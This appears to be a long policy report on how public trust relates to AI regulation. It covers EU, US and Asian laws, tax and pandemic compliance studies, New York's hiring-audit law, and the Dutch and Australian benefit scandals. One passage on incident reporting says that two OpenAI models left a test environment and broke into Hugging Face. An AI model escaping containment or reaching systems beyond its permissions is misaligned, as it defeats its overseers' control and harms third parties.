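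| Size of the AI industry | A low-trust country avoids strict rules to protect its large AI firms | A low-trust country has few AI firms to lose |
| State capacity | A distrusted government lacks the staff to write or enforce a strict law | A trusted, capable government manages with informal supervision |
| Legal tradition | A low-trust country leaves new problems to courts and existing regulators | A low-trust country has a habit of writing detailed codes |
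| Copying | A high-trust country adopts a strict foreign law because it is ready-made | Several low-trust countries copy the same strict law |
| Lobbying | Firms block a law that a distrustful public wants | Big firms in a low-trust country support rules that smaller rivals can't afford |

#### Legal tradition

Legal tradition fits the eight cases best. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Singapore are mainly common-law countries, where judges' past decisions are an important source of law. All five score 0, although their trust ranges from 31% to 81%. Japan, South Korea and most of the EU have civil-law systems, which rely more on comprehensive written codes.

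Of the 15 possible pairs, 10 fit the claim that civil-law jurisdictions have stricter AI laws, 5 are tied and none contradict it. If American state and city laws are counted, 9 pairs fit, 5 are tied and 1 contradicts it.

This result deserves the same suspicion as the counts for trust. If two of the eight jurisdictions were picked at random to have AI laws, both would be civil-law jurisdictions in 3 of the 28 possible pairs, or about 11%. With only eight jurisdictions, anyone who tries enough explanations will find one that fits. There are also exceptions, since Switzerland has a civil-law system but no general AI law, and Colorado passed one in a common-law system.

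#### EU membership and the AI industry

EU membership determines AI law in many countries. In the Ipsos poll, 33% of Hungarians and 61% of Poles trust their government to regulate AI, yet the same AI Act applies in both countries. But membership can't explain why the EU wanted a strict law, or why South Korea and Vietnam followed.

The size of its AI industry may explain why the United States has resisted federal rules. Private investment in AI there reached $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, compared with $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. A government has more to lose from strict rules if they would restrict domestic firms. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria, which have no leading AI developers, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. But no country in that sample has a leading developer, so the sample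 can't show whether countries with one regulate less.

Industry size explains the other countries' zeros much less well. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, India and Singapore have much smaller AI industries than the United States, but they have no strict law either. Their governments may be holding back to attract AI firms or help them grow. A large industry and the hope of one could both lead to weak rules, which makes this explanation hard to disprove.

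#### State capacity and copying

A lack of staff and money may explain lenient rules in some poorer countries, but not in Singapore or the United Kingdom, which could both afford an AI regulator. Enacted law is also a poor measure of what a state can do, because a government without competent inspectors can still copy a strict statute.

A global company that must meet EU standards may apply them everywhere, then ask other governments to adopt similar rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds traces of it in India's data protection law, which borrows EU vocabulary even where its structure differs. The paper argues that developing countries will choose between foreign regulatory models mostly by how much each costs to adopt. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026)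 reports a common criticism that EU rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity.

The Brussels effect may be weaker for AI than it was for privacy. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but supply the full EU paperwork only in Europe, and so has no reason to want EU rules in other countries. They also cite opposing work, which argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much.

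When countries copy each other's AI laws, statistical comparisons are weaker because the countries' decisions aren't independent. If South Korea and Vietnam both took their risk categories from the EU, the three laws aren't three fully separate decisions. Low trust could still make a government more willing to copy a respected foreign law, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

#### Lobbying

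Lobbying has influenced AI rules in places with very different levels of trust. eNCA reports that technology companies lobby the divided US Congress heavily and that it has passed no federal AI law. However, Congress has also repeatedly refused to override the state laws that Trump wants to block. European companies won a delay to the EU's rules on high-risk systems, and Indian start-ups helped defeat their government's permission requirement.

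Lobbying could also reverse the apparent effect of trust. If politicians give in to technology companies, the law stays weak, and people who see this happening may trust the government less on AI. Low trust and weak law would then occur together, as they do in the United States, even if distrust by itself made politicians somewhat more willing to regulate.

#### Separating the causes

Researchers usually separate causes like these with a regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. That can't work with eight jurisdictions, because trust and the six other causes would require seven estimates, plus one for the starting level. Eight estimates can fit eight scores perfectly even if the numbers are random.

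Following the same countries over time would be more useful than adding more countries, because many countries share the EU's law, borrow from it or have no binding AI law. A country's legal tradition and EU membership rarely change, but trust can rise or fall sharply within a few years. If governments tended to tighten their AI bills after trust fell and relax them after it recovered, legal tradition and EU membership could not explain the pattern.

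## How trust affects compliance with AI rules

People may obey a rule because they accept the authority that made it, or because they expect a fine for breaking it. Trust should mostly affect the first motive. Studies of taxes and COVID-19 restrictions suggest that people comply somewhat more with authorities they trust. But those studies are about individuals, and AI laws mostly regulate firms. Loopholes, weak enforcement and business interests explain firms' documented responses to AI rules better than trust does.

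### Accepting a rule or fearing a fine

The psychologist Tom Tyler compared the two motives in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later, about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught.

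Tyler also found that legitimacy depended more on how fairly officials treated people than on whether people got the result they wanted. This idea, called procedural justice, implies that an employer who loses a dispute with the labour inspectorate over hiring software may still follow its next order if the inspectors listened, explained their decision and treated other employers the same way.

The Chicago results rely on people's own accounts of their offences, and people who respect the police may be less willing to admit to shoplifting. But later research also links trust to compliance. *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID‐19 Vaccine* cites a study of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, where people with low trust in the government complied less with public health policies.

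### Trust and power in tax research

Tax researchers combine both motives in the "slippery slope" framework, which the psychologist Erich Kirchler and colleagues developed in 2007 and 2008. In this framework, trust is the belief that the tax authorities are benevolent and work for the common good, and power is the belief that they can detect and punish evasion. Either can produce high compliance, but trust makes people pay voluntarily, while power makes them pay because they feel forced to. The name comes from a graph in which compliance slopes downward as both trust and power fall.

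The largest test is by Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*. They asked 14,509 students to imagine running a business in Varosia, an invented country as large and populous as their own. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the authorities, which varied in whether they were transparent, helpful and trusted, and in whether they were good at catching and punishing tax evaders. Students then rated statements about paying tax from 1 to 9.

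The table shows the average answers that the study's statistical model gives for men of average age. Women gave somewhat more compliant answers.

| Tax authorities | Intends to pay honestly | Pays out of duty | Pays out of fear | Would evade tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low power | 4.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| High trust, low power | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Low trust, high power | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
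| High trust, high power | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

Trust alone raised the intention to pay by 1.43 points and power alone by 1.64. Together they raised it by 2.70 points, less than the sum of their separate effects. Trust had a positive effect in all 44 countries, and power in all but Pakistan. The effect of power varied much more than that of trust, from 0.70 points in India to 3.08 in Japan.

Power without trust also had a cost, because it slightly reduced people's sense of duty. When the authorities were trusted, power slightly increased it.

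The last column may be the most relevant to AI. It comes from questions about specific opportunities to evade tax, such as leaving a cash payment off a tax return when the customer didn't want an invoice. Trust reduced the willingness to evade by 0.56 points, twice as much as power did. One possible reason is that even a powerful authority has trouble tracing cash. A regulator may have similar trouble finding out how an employer uses its hiring software. But trust, power, age and sex together explained only about 6% of the variation in these answers.

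Batrancea and colleagues suggest that the combined effect of trust and power is smaller than the sum of their separate effects because strict enforcement can provoke resistance, especially in places like Sweden and Switzerland where people already comply. The smaller effect could also result from the response scale, since someone who already answers 8 out of 9 can rise by only one point.

Most of the students were studying economics or business, and the taxes in Varosia were hypothetical. Batrancea and colleagues note that earlier research on representative samples of self-employed taxpayers also supported the framework. A bigger problem for comparing countries is that the "high trust" description mostly listed good conduct by the authority, such as free advice and transparency. The experiment therefore shows how people might respond to a trustworthy authority, but not what happens when the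 public distrusts it anyway.

### Trust and COVID-19 restrictions

Evidence on real behaviour comes from the first COVID-19 lockdowns. In *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) used Google location data to compare 233 regions in 19 European countries between 16 February and 5 April 2020. They measured trust in politicians with a 2016 survey, so the handling of the pandemic couldn't have affected the answers.

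Before the lockdowns, people in high-trust and low-trust regions of the same country changed their movements by about the same amount. Afterwards, people in the high-trust regions cut theirs more. Mobility for shopping and recreation was 1.8% to 2.6% lower in regions where trust was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between regions). Trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed, showed no such difference.

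The size of the effect is uncertain. In a later summary, Bargain and Aminjonov report that high-trust regions reduced their mobility by about 15% more than low-trust ones. Those regions differ in trust by more than one standard deviation, but the estimate of deaths that one standard deviation more trust would have prevented by mid-April also rose, from about 4,400 to about 10,000.

Other differences between regions could have contributed. If trusting regions have more office workers, for example, more of their people could have stayed at home once the lockdown began. The analysis controlled for unemployment and population density, but not for the kinds of jobs people had.

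Trust made the most difference where lockdowns were strictest. In the tax experiment, trust mattered slightly less when the authorities were powerful. Both findings can hold, because a strict lockdown may be poorly policed. A government that forbids a lot but can check very little depends heavily on people's goodwill, and an AI law could easily put a regulator in that position.

Compliance may also depend on whom people trust. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* draws the distinction in its title, which suggests that trust in an AI regulator could matter more than trust in the prime minister. However, *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* notes that early studies sometimes linked mistrust to greater compliance, perhaps because people who doubted the government could protect them took more care.

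### What changes when firms must comply

Trust in government may affect companies' compliance with AI rules less than it affects whether people pay taxes or follow health rules. People may feel a duty to pay their share or fear infection. A software company's managers may too, but its lawyers estimate the cost of obeying a rule and the cost of breaking it. Many companies that AI laws affect are also foreign, and an American developer that sells a model in Greece has no obvious reason to care how much Greeks trust their government.

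Public trust could still affect firms indirectly. Batrancea and colleagues point out that people who trust the tax authorities are more willing to help them, for instance by reporting evasion. Job applicants who trust the labour inspectorate may report a suspicious hiring tool, and so may an engineer at the company that made it. Such reports would make the regulator more powerful, so the company would comply because the public trusts the regulator, even if the company itself does not. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

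Firms also have their own relationship with the regulator, which is central to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The book argues that regulators should start with persuasion and punish only firms that don't cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite picture the options as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with advice or a warning. Firms that resist face fines, then criminal charges or the loss of a licence. A firm that starts to cooperate again gets milder treatment.

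This approach requires trust in both directions. The regulator has to believe that a firm's account of its own problems is honest, and the firm has to believe that honesty won't be punished. Suppose a company discovers that its hiring tool rejects older applicants, and that fixing it would cost €1 million. If the company says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the regulator will find out, fine it €5 million and make it fix the tool anyway. The average cost of silence, in millions of euros, is:

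0.3 × (5 + 1) = 1.8

The regulator has promised not to fine companies that come forward. If the company thinks there is a chance *q* that the regulator will break this promise, the average cost of reporting is:

1 + 5*q*

Reporting is cheaper only if *q* is below 0.16, so a fairly small doubt is enough to stop the company from reporting. If the chance of discovery were 60% instead of 30%, silence would cost €3.6 million and the company would report unless *q* was above 0.52. When a regulator is good at finding problems, a company therefore needs less trust in it to report them.

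Trust between a regulator and a firm can conflict with public trust. Private negotiations between them may look like collusion to people who already suspect that inspectors serve employers. Their government may then demand visible punishments that break the regulator's promises to the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting public interest groups see the same information as the regulator and join the negotiations. A trade union could do this for hiring software.

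Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the EU's AI Office as very cooperative until its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that if companies don't cooperate, the Commission can now evaluate their models, restrict market access, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

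The arrangement still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of recent safety incidents.

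### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act will also depend on the honesty of companies that make hiring tools, because they assess their own products. From December 2027, a maker will have to check its quality procedures and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration that the product complies, and register it in an EU database.

This resembles a tax return, which the taxpayer fills in and the authorities only sometimes check. As with tax, some companies may make honest mistakes, some may cheat, and some may decide that the rules don't apply to them. The Act exempts certain tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and the maker is the first to judge whether its product qualifies. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that profiles applicants can't.

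Weak enforcement seems a bigger threat to this system than low public trust. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for the Act, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders which argues that the most demanding duties for these models also rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to verify.

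Once the rules for hiring tools apply, they will offer an unusually good test of whether national trust affects compliance, because 27 countries with very different levels of trust will share the same law. But a country with skilled inspectors will discover more violations, so it could appear less compliant than a country that rarely inspects. Many companies will also sell the same tool across the EU, and its quality won't depend on the level of trust in each country.

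### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives a first indication of how AI companies respond to voluntary commitments. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most advanced models only, safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and prove in some other way that they do.

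Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Another version of the list has 28, mainly because it includes several small organisations. Neither version includes Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

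Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Self-interest explains these choices better than public trust in the companies' home countries. Meta, xAI, Google and OpenAI are all American, so home-country trust can't explain why they chose differently. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI's choice also fits this explanation, because a company acting only on trust or distrust of the Commission would be more likely to accept or reject the whole code.

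Trust between companies and the regulator may still have played some part, since a promise of lighter treatment matters only to a company that expects the Commission to keep it. But signing a code is much easier than following it, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties only since August 2026.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a law on hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required covered employers to tell applicants that they use an automated tool and to publish a summary of their yearly bias audits, which cover race and gender.

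For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers checked the results, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. These figures may be slightly too high for large employers in general, because the researchers deliberately included some that they already knew had published audits.

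Some of that 95% may have been exempt, because the law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The employer decides which description fits, and outsiders can't check. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, since an employer that publishes nothing could be either disobeying the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

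Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid low ratios, but publishing one could help an applicant sue under other laws. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

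These employers face the same choice as the company that discovers its tool rejects older applicants. They may accept the city's right to require an audit but still fear that someone will use the results against them, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes honestly.

The penalties might outweigh that fear if the city enforced them. They can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. But in a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least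 17 possible problems in the same 32.

A rough calculation shows how far this could weaken the deterrent. Suppose an employer breaks the law for a whole year and one applicant telephones to complain. If a quarter of calls reach the right department and its staff notice one problem in 17, the expected fine is:

$547,500 × 1/4 × 1/17 ≈ $8,000

The real figure could be higher or lower, because applicants can complain in other ways and the one-in-17 rate comes from reviews of published audits rather than investigations of complaints. But a company worried about a discrimination lawsuit would probably accept a risk of that size.

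The loophole best explains why so few employers published anything, since most of those that answered said they were exempt. Weak enforcement let employers claim the exemption too broadly, or ignore the law altogether, with little risk. Neither study measured whether employers trusted the city, so trust could also have had an effect, but the loophole and weak enforcement are enough to explain the result. Public trust could matter more in future, because the city has agreed to handle complaints better, and applicants will need to believe that complaining is worth the trouble.

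## How oversight raises or lowers trust in return

Oversight can raise trust if people see it prevent harm, but it can lower trust if it fails in public or exposes failures that nobody knew about. Hardly any country has enforced a binding AI law for long enough to show which effect is stronger. The closest evidence comes from a survey about governments' own use of AI and from two scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, in which governments used automated systems to reclaim benefits that people had often been entitled to. Trust in national politics later fell sharply in the Netherlands but rose in Australia, and the scandals probably explain only a small part of either change.

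### Three sources of legitimacy

An authority has legitimacy when people accept its right to make rules, even if they dislike a particular rule. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced legitimacy to who has a say ("input") and what results the authority achieves ("output"). Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, how fairly and openly the process between them runs ("throughput"). The table applies all three to a regulator of hiring software.

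| Source | What would support the regulator's legitimacy | What would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a say | An elected parliament sets its task, and job applicants and employers can influence its rules | Software companies write the rules in private |
| How fairly the process runs | It hears both sides, gives reasons, treats similar companies alike and allows appeals | It ignores complaints or never explains its decisions |
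| What results it brings | Fewer applicants lose jobs to biased software, at a reasonable cost | Biased tools stay on sale, or useful ones disappear |

Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak public input, and strong public input for poor results, but that a corrupt or unfair process damages legitimacy regardless of both.

An AI regulator may depend on fair process for public trust more than most authorities do, because its successes are hard to see. Applicants can tell whether it answered their complaint, but not whether it prevented discrimination against them. Yet when governments use AI themselves, people have less confidence in the process than in the results. The OECD's 2025 survey found that 43% of people were confident that government AI would provide better-tailored services and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 37% were confident that humans would keep control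 of critical decisions, 35% that people would be treated fairly, and 34% that agencies would be open about how they use AI.

Dutch tax surveys also suggest that process matters. In the *Fiscale Monitor 2024*, a yearly survey by the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), trust in the office correlated at 0.83 with the feeling that it treats people properly. The figure overstates the link, because the trust score includes statements about honesty and equal treatment. Strictness mattered much less. People who thought "strict" described the office perfectly gave it an average grade of 6.2 out of 10, while those who thought the word didn't fit at all gave it 7.3. Average grades varied much more with trust, from 4.0 among people with very low trust to 7.6 among those with very high trust. If AI regulation works similarly, a regulator could enforce its rules firmly without losing much goodwill, as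 long as people think it is fair.

### Does good regulation make people more optimistic about AI?

The OECD used a regression to find which opinions of government are associated with optimism about government use of AI. It measured optimism by how many of six expectations a person was confident government AI would meet. The explanatory variables were trust in the national government and civil service, satisfaction with administrative services, and every opinion about governance that the survey measured. The regression also controlled for country, education, demographic characteristics and knowledge of AI.

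People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident, on average, about 0.75 more of the six expectations than otherwise similar people. No other opinion of government was as strongly linked to this confidence.

| Difference between otherwise similar people | Additional expectations, out of six |
|---|---|
| Expects appropriate regulation of new technologies | 0.75 |
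| Could explain AI to others, compared with not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Expects government to balance the interests of generations | 0.40 |
| Expects the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Is aged 18 to 29, compared with 50 or over | 0.35 |
| Expects agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |

The OECD sees potential for a "virtuous cycle" in these results, in which better governance makes government AI more trustworthy, and good experiences with it then raise trust in government. But the regression compares different people at one point in time, so it can't show that regulation comes first. People who already like AI may assume that the government will handle it well, especially since the question asks about regulation that helps people use technology. Some people may also think well of government in general. The link with greenhouse gas emissions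 suggests this, because climate policy has little to do with AI. Controlling for trust should remove some of the effect of this goodwill, but probably not all of it.

Even if regulation caused the optimism, the effect would be modest. The six percentages in the survey add up to an average of about 2.2 expectations per person. If ten people in a hundred switched from expecting bad regulation to expecting good regulation, that average would rise by less than 0.08 (0.1 × 0.75). The second half of the cycle, from optimism about AI back to trust in government, would still need separate evidence.

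Changes over time give little support so far to the idea that AI laws raise public confidence. The average share of people who expect appropriate regulation of new technologies barely changed between 2023 and 2025, although the EU adopted its AI Act in that period. South Korea had the largest increase (12 points, to 54%) and passed its AI Basic Act during those years, but it also changed president. Confidence also rose by at least five points in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which have no general AI law.

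### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The data protection authority later fined the office for discrimination. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the authority found that the office had unlawfully processed information about applicants' dual nationality.

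Once officials found a problem, they applied an "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, as the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* describes it. If a parent received €12,000 towards childcare that cost €15,000, but could prove paying only €2,800 of the remaining €3,000 they owed, the tax office could reclaim the full €12,000. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed €160, the benefit's share of the missing €200. If the tax office also labelled the parent a fraudster, it could refuse repayment in instalments.

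The OECD puts too much of the blame for the wrongful accusations on the algorithm. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the unjust repayments from 2004, nine years before the algorithm came into use. The harsh policy had plenty of input legitimacy, or democratic support, but the process was unfair and the results were disastrous. The public administration scholar Martijn van der Steen told Erasmus Magazine in *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) that managers, ministers and members of parliament had all pushed for a tough approach to fraud. The public had wanted one too.

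#### How many people it harmed

Early estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents. By the end of 2025, 69,577 had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. Social workers also removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though not necessarily because of the repayments.

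The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly, which would return the total to roughly the early estimate. Sandra Palmen, the responsible junior minister, called the report incorrect in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the office's records show only that it sent parents a standard letter, not whether or how they replied, and refused to reopen the cases. In 2017, as a lawyer at the tax office, Palmen had warned managers that they were treating parents unlawfully, but they ignored her.

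#### What happened to trust

A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The table combines figures on trust in parliament from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* with grades for the tax office from the Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025).

| Year | Trust in parliament, second quarter | Private taxpayers' grade for the tax office (1 to 10) | Tax advisers' grade |
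|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42% | 6.60 | 6.51 |
| 2020 | 58% | 6.45 | 6.58 |
| 2021 | 41% | 6.08 | 6.62 |
| 2022 | 31% | 6.12 | 6.45 |
| 2023 | – | 5.92 | 6.43 |
| 2024 | – | 6.24 | 6.81 |
| 2025 | – | 6.44 | 6.87 |

Most of the fall in trust in parliament doesn't fit the timing of the scandal. Trust jumped at the start of the pandemic and was back to its 2019 level by mid-2021. It fell well below that level only in 2022, reaching 25% at the end of the year. By then, the Netherlands had been through a record-long coalition negotiation and high inflation, and the same prime minister and four parties had returned to office.

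Snel, Engbersen and colleagues (2023), in *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, tie the decline in trust to the pandemic. They surveyed 50,473 people, some of them repeatedly, and found that trust in the national government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021 as discontent with COVID-19 policy grew. They mention the benefits scandal as one of several other concerns but did not measure its effect. The scandal hit families with foreign roots hardest, yet trust fell by about the same amount regardless of migration background. However, only about 3% of respondents had a non-Western background, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

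The grades for the tax office are better evidence that the scandal reduced trust. Between 2019 and 2021, private taxpayers lowered their grade by half a point, while tax advisers, who deal with the office all the time, slightly raised theirs. The service evidently hadn't got worse, so private taxpayers were probably reacting to the news, though the pandemic may also have made them more negative. The Belastingdienst also found that people came to see it as less reliable and careful but no less expert, which fits a scandal about unfairness better than one about incompetence.

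Grades have mostly recovered, but a separate score for trust in the tax office fell again among private taxpayers in 2025. Trust in the courts hardly suffered. In 2022, 77% of people trusted the judiciary, a slightly larger share than a decade earlier, although the country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

#### What changed in oversight

Parliament has since allowed proportionate repayments, and the government has created a public register of the algorithms it uses. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) gained a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. It had already fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits scandal, and in 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The finance ministry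 had to pay both fines to the national treasury, so they can't have been much of a deterrent.

A new inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs (the Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane) opened in 2022, partly because of the scandal. It complains that politicians have discussed a fundamental reform of the benefits system for years without deciding on one. Nobody has tested whether any of these changes affected trust.

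### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, which ran from 2015, used simple arithmetic rather than AI in the modern sense. Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, calculates benefits from what people earn each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to prove the system wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. If the person didn't, Centrelink demanded repayment.

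With invented numbers, suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. The person truthfully reports no income while on benefits and owes nothing. But the system spreads the A$26,000 of earnings over the whole year:

Average income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

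Benefit the system allows: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

Supposed debt: (500 − 50) × 13 = A$5,850

The calculation is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who move in and out of work don't.

The Federal Court approved a settlement over Robodebt in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard evidence of suicides among those affected. Its July 2023 report concluded that Robodebt had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities.

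#### Trust rose after the inquiry

The commission's conclusion is hard to see in national surveys. The government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Government's trust deficit could bite reform* reports that confidence in the government fell by 10.9 percentage points between October 2019 and January 2020, but the government also handled catastrophic bushfires badly in those months. Confidence rose early in the pandemic, then fell again by June 2021. Roy Morgan (2022), a polling company, blames that decline on the fires, the end of wage subsidies, sex scandals in parliament and slow vaccination.

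In the OECD's surveys, the share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in the federal government rose from 38% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The first survey came after Robodebt had ended, so the surveys can't show how much the scheme had reduced trust. Australians had also elected a new government in May 2022, which set up the royal commission, and the inquiry mostly embarrassed that government's opponents. Dutch voters, by contrast, got back the leader whose cabinet had resigned. This could help explain why trust rose in Australia and fell in the Netherlands, but two countries are too few to tell.

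Opinions of Centrelink itself are closer to what one would expect after the scandal. In 2023, it came last among the public services ranked for trust, at 63%, according to YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most*. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) lists it among five agencies where trust or satisfaction has since risen by more than five points. Australians whose trust in public services had grown mostly mentioned shorter waits, better websites, clearer communication and helpful staff. People may value these improvements without knowing of any change in oversight. None of these surveys followed the people who had received false debts, whose trust may never have recovered.

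#### What changed in oversight

Some checks on Robodebt had existed all along. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the department didn't appeal them, so no higher court considered the question and the scheme continued.

The government accepted nearly all of the royal commission's 57 recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal opened in 2024, along with a revived council that looks for systemic problems in government decisions. Federal agencies must now publish statements about how they use AI, and from 10 December 2026, privacy law will require many organisations to disclose the kinds of significant decisions they automate. These duties make automated systems more visible, but disclosure alone doesn't prevent an agency from using an unlawful calculation.

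### When trust is undeserved

Before the scandal, private taxpayers' average grade for the Dutch tax office rose from 6.16 in 2016 to 6.60 in 2019, while the office was still wrongly ruining families. Norris calls such misplaced confidence credulous trust. Reasonable people can have it, since most taxpayers never claimed childcare benefits and may have had good reasons to be satisfied with how the office handled their own affairs. The fall in their grades after 2019 was at least partly a correction, because it brought opinion closer to the facts.

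Cynical distrust also does harm, because cynics don't bother to report problems even to a competent regulator. Credulous people may not report them either, because they assume someone has already checked. The most useful complaints may come from sceptics, who think the regulator could be wrong but might listen. A government that tries to maximise trust could therefore make its regulator worse, particularly if it does so by hiding failures.

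*The Bidirectional Relationship between Political Trust and AI Regulation* (Ortiz Quintairos Jorge, 2026), a conference paper based on a literature review, combines political trust with regulatory capacity. The table's two middle rows follow the paper's argument, and the other two are extrapolation.

| Political trust | Regulatory capacity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | People accept the rules, and the rules work |
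| High | Weak | Complacency: symbolic measures take the place of real action |
| Low | Strong | Regulation can work, but the regulator must show its competence quickly and visibly |
| Low | Weak | Rules fail, and the failure confirms people's suspicions |

A trusted government may become complacent because nobody presses it to prove that its rules work. India, where trust is high and guidelines are mostly voluntary, might be an example. But the same is true of Singapore, which could afford a capable regulator, so voluntary rules may be a deliberate choice rather than a sign of complacency.

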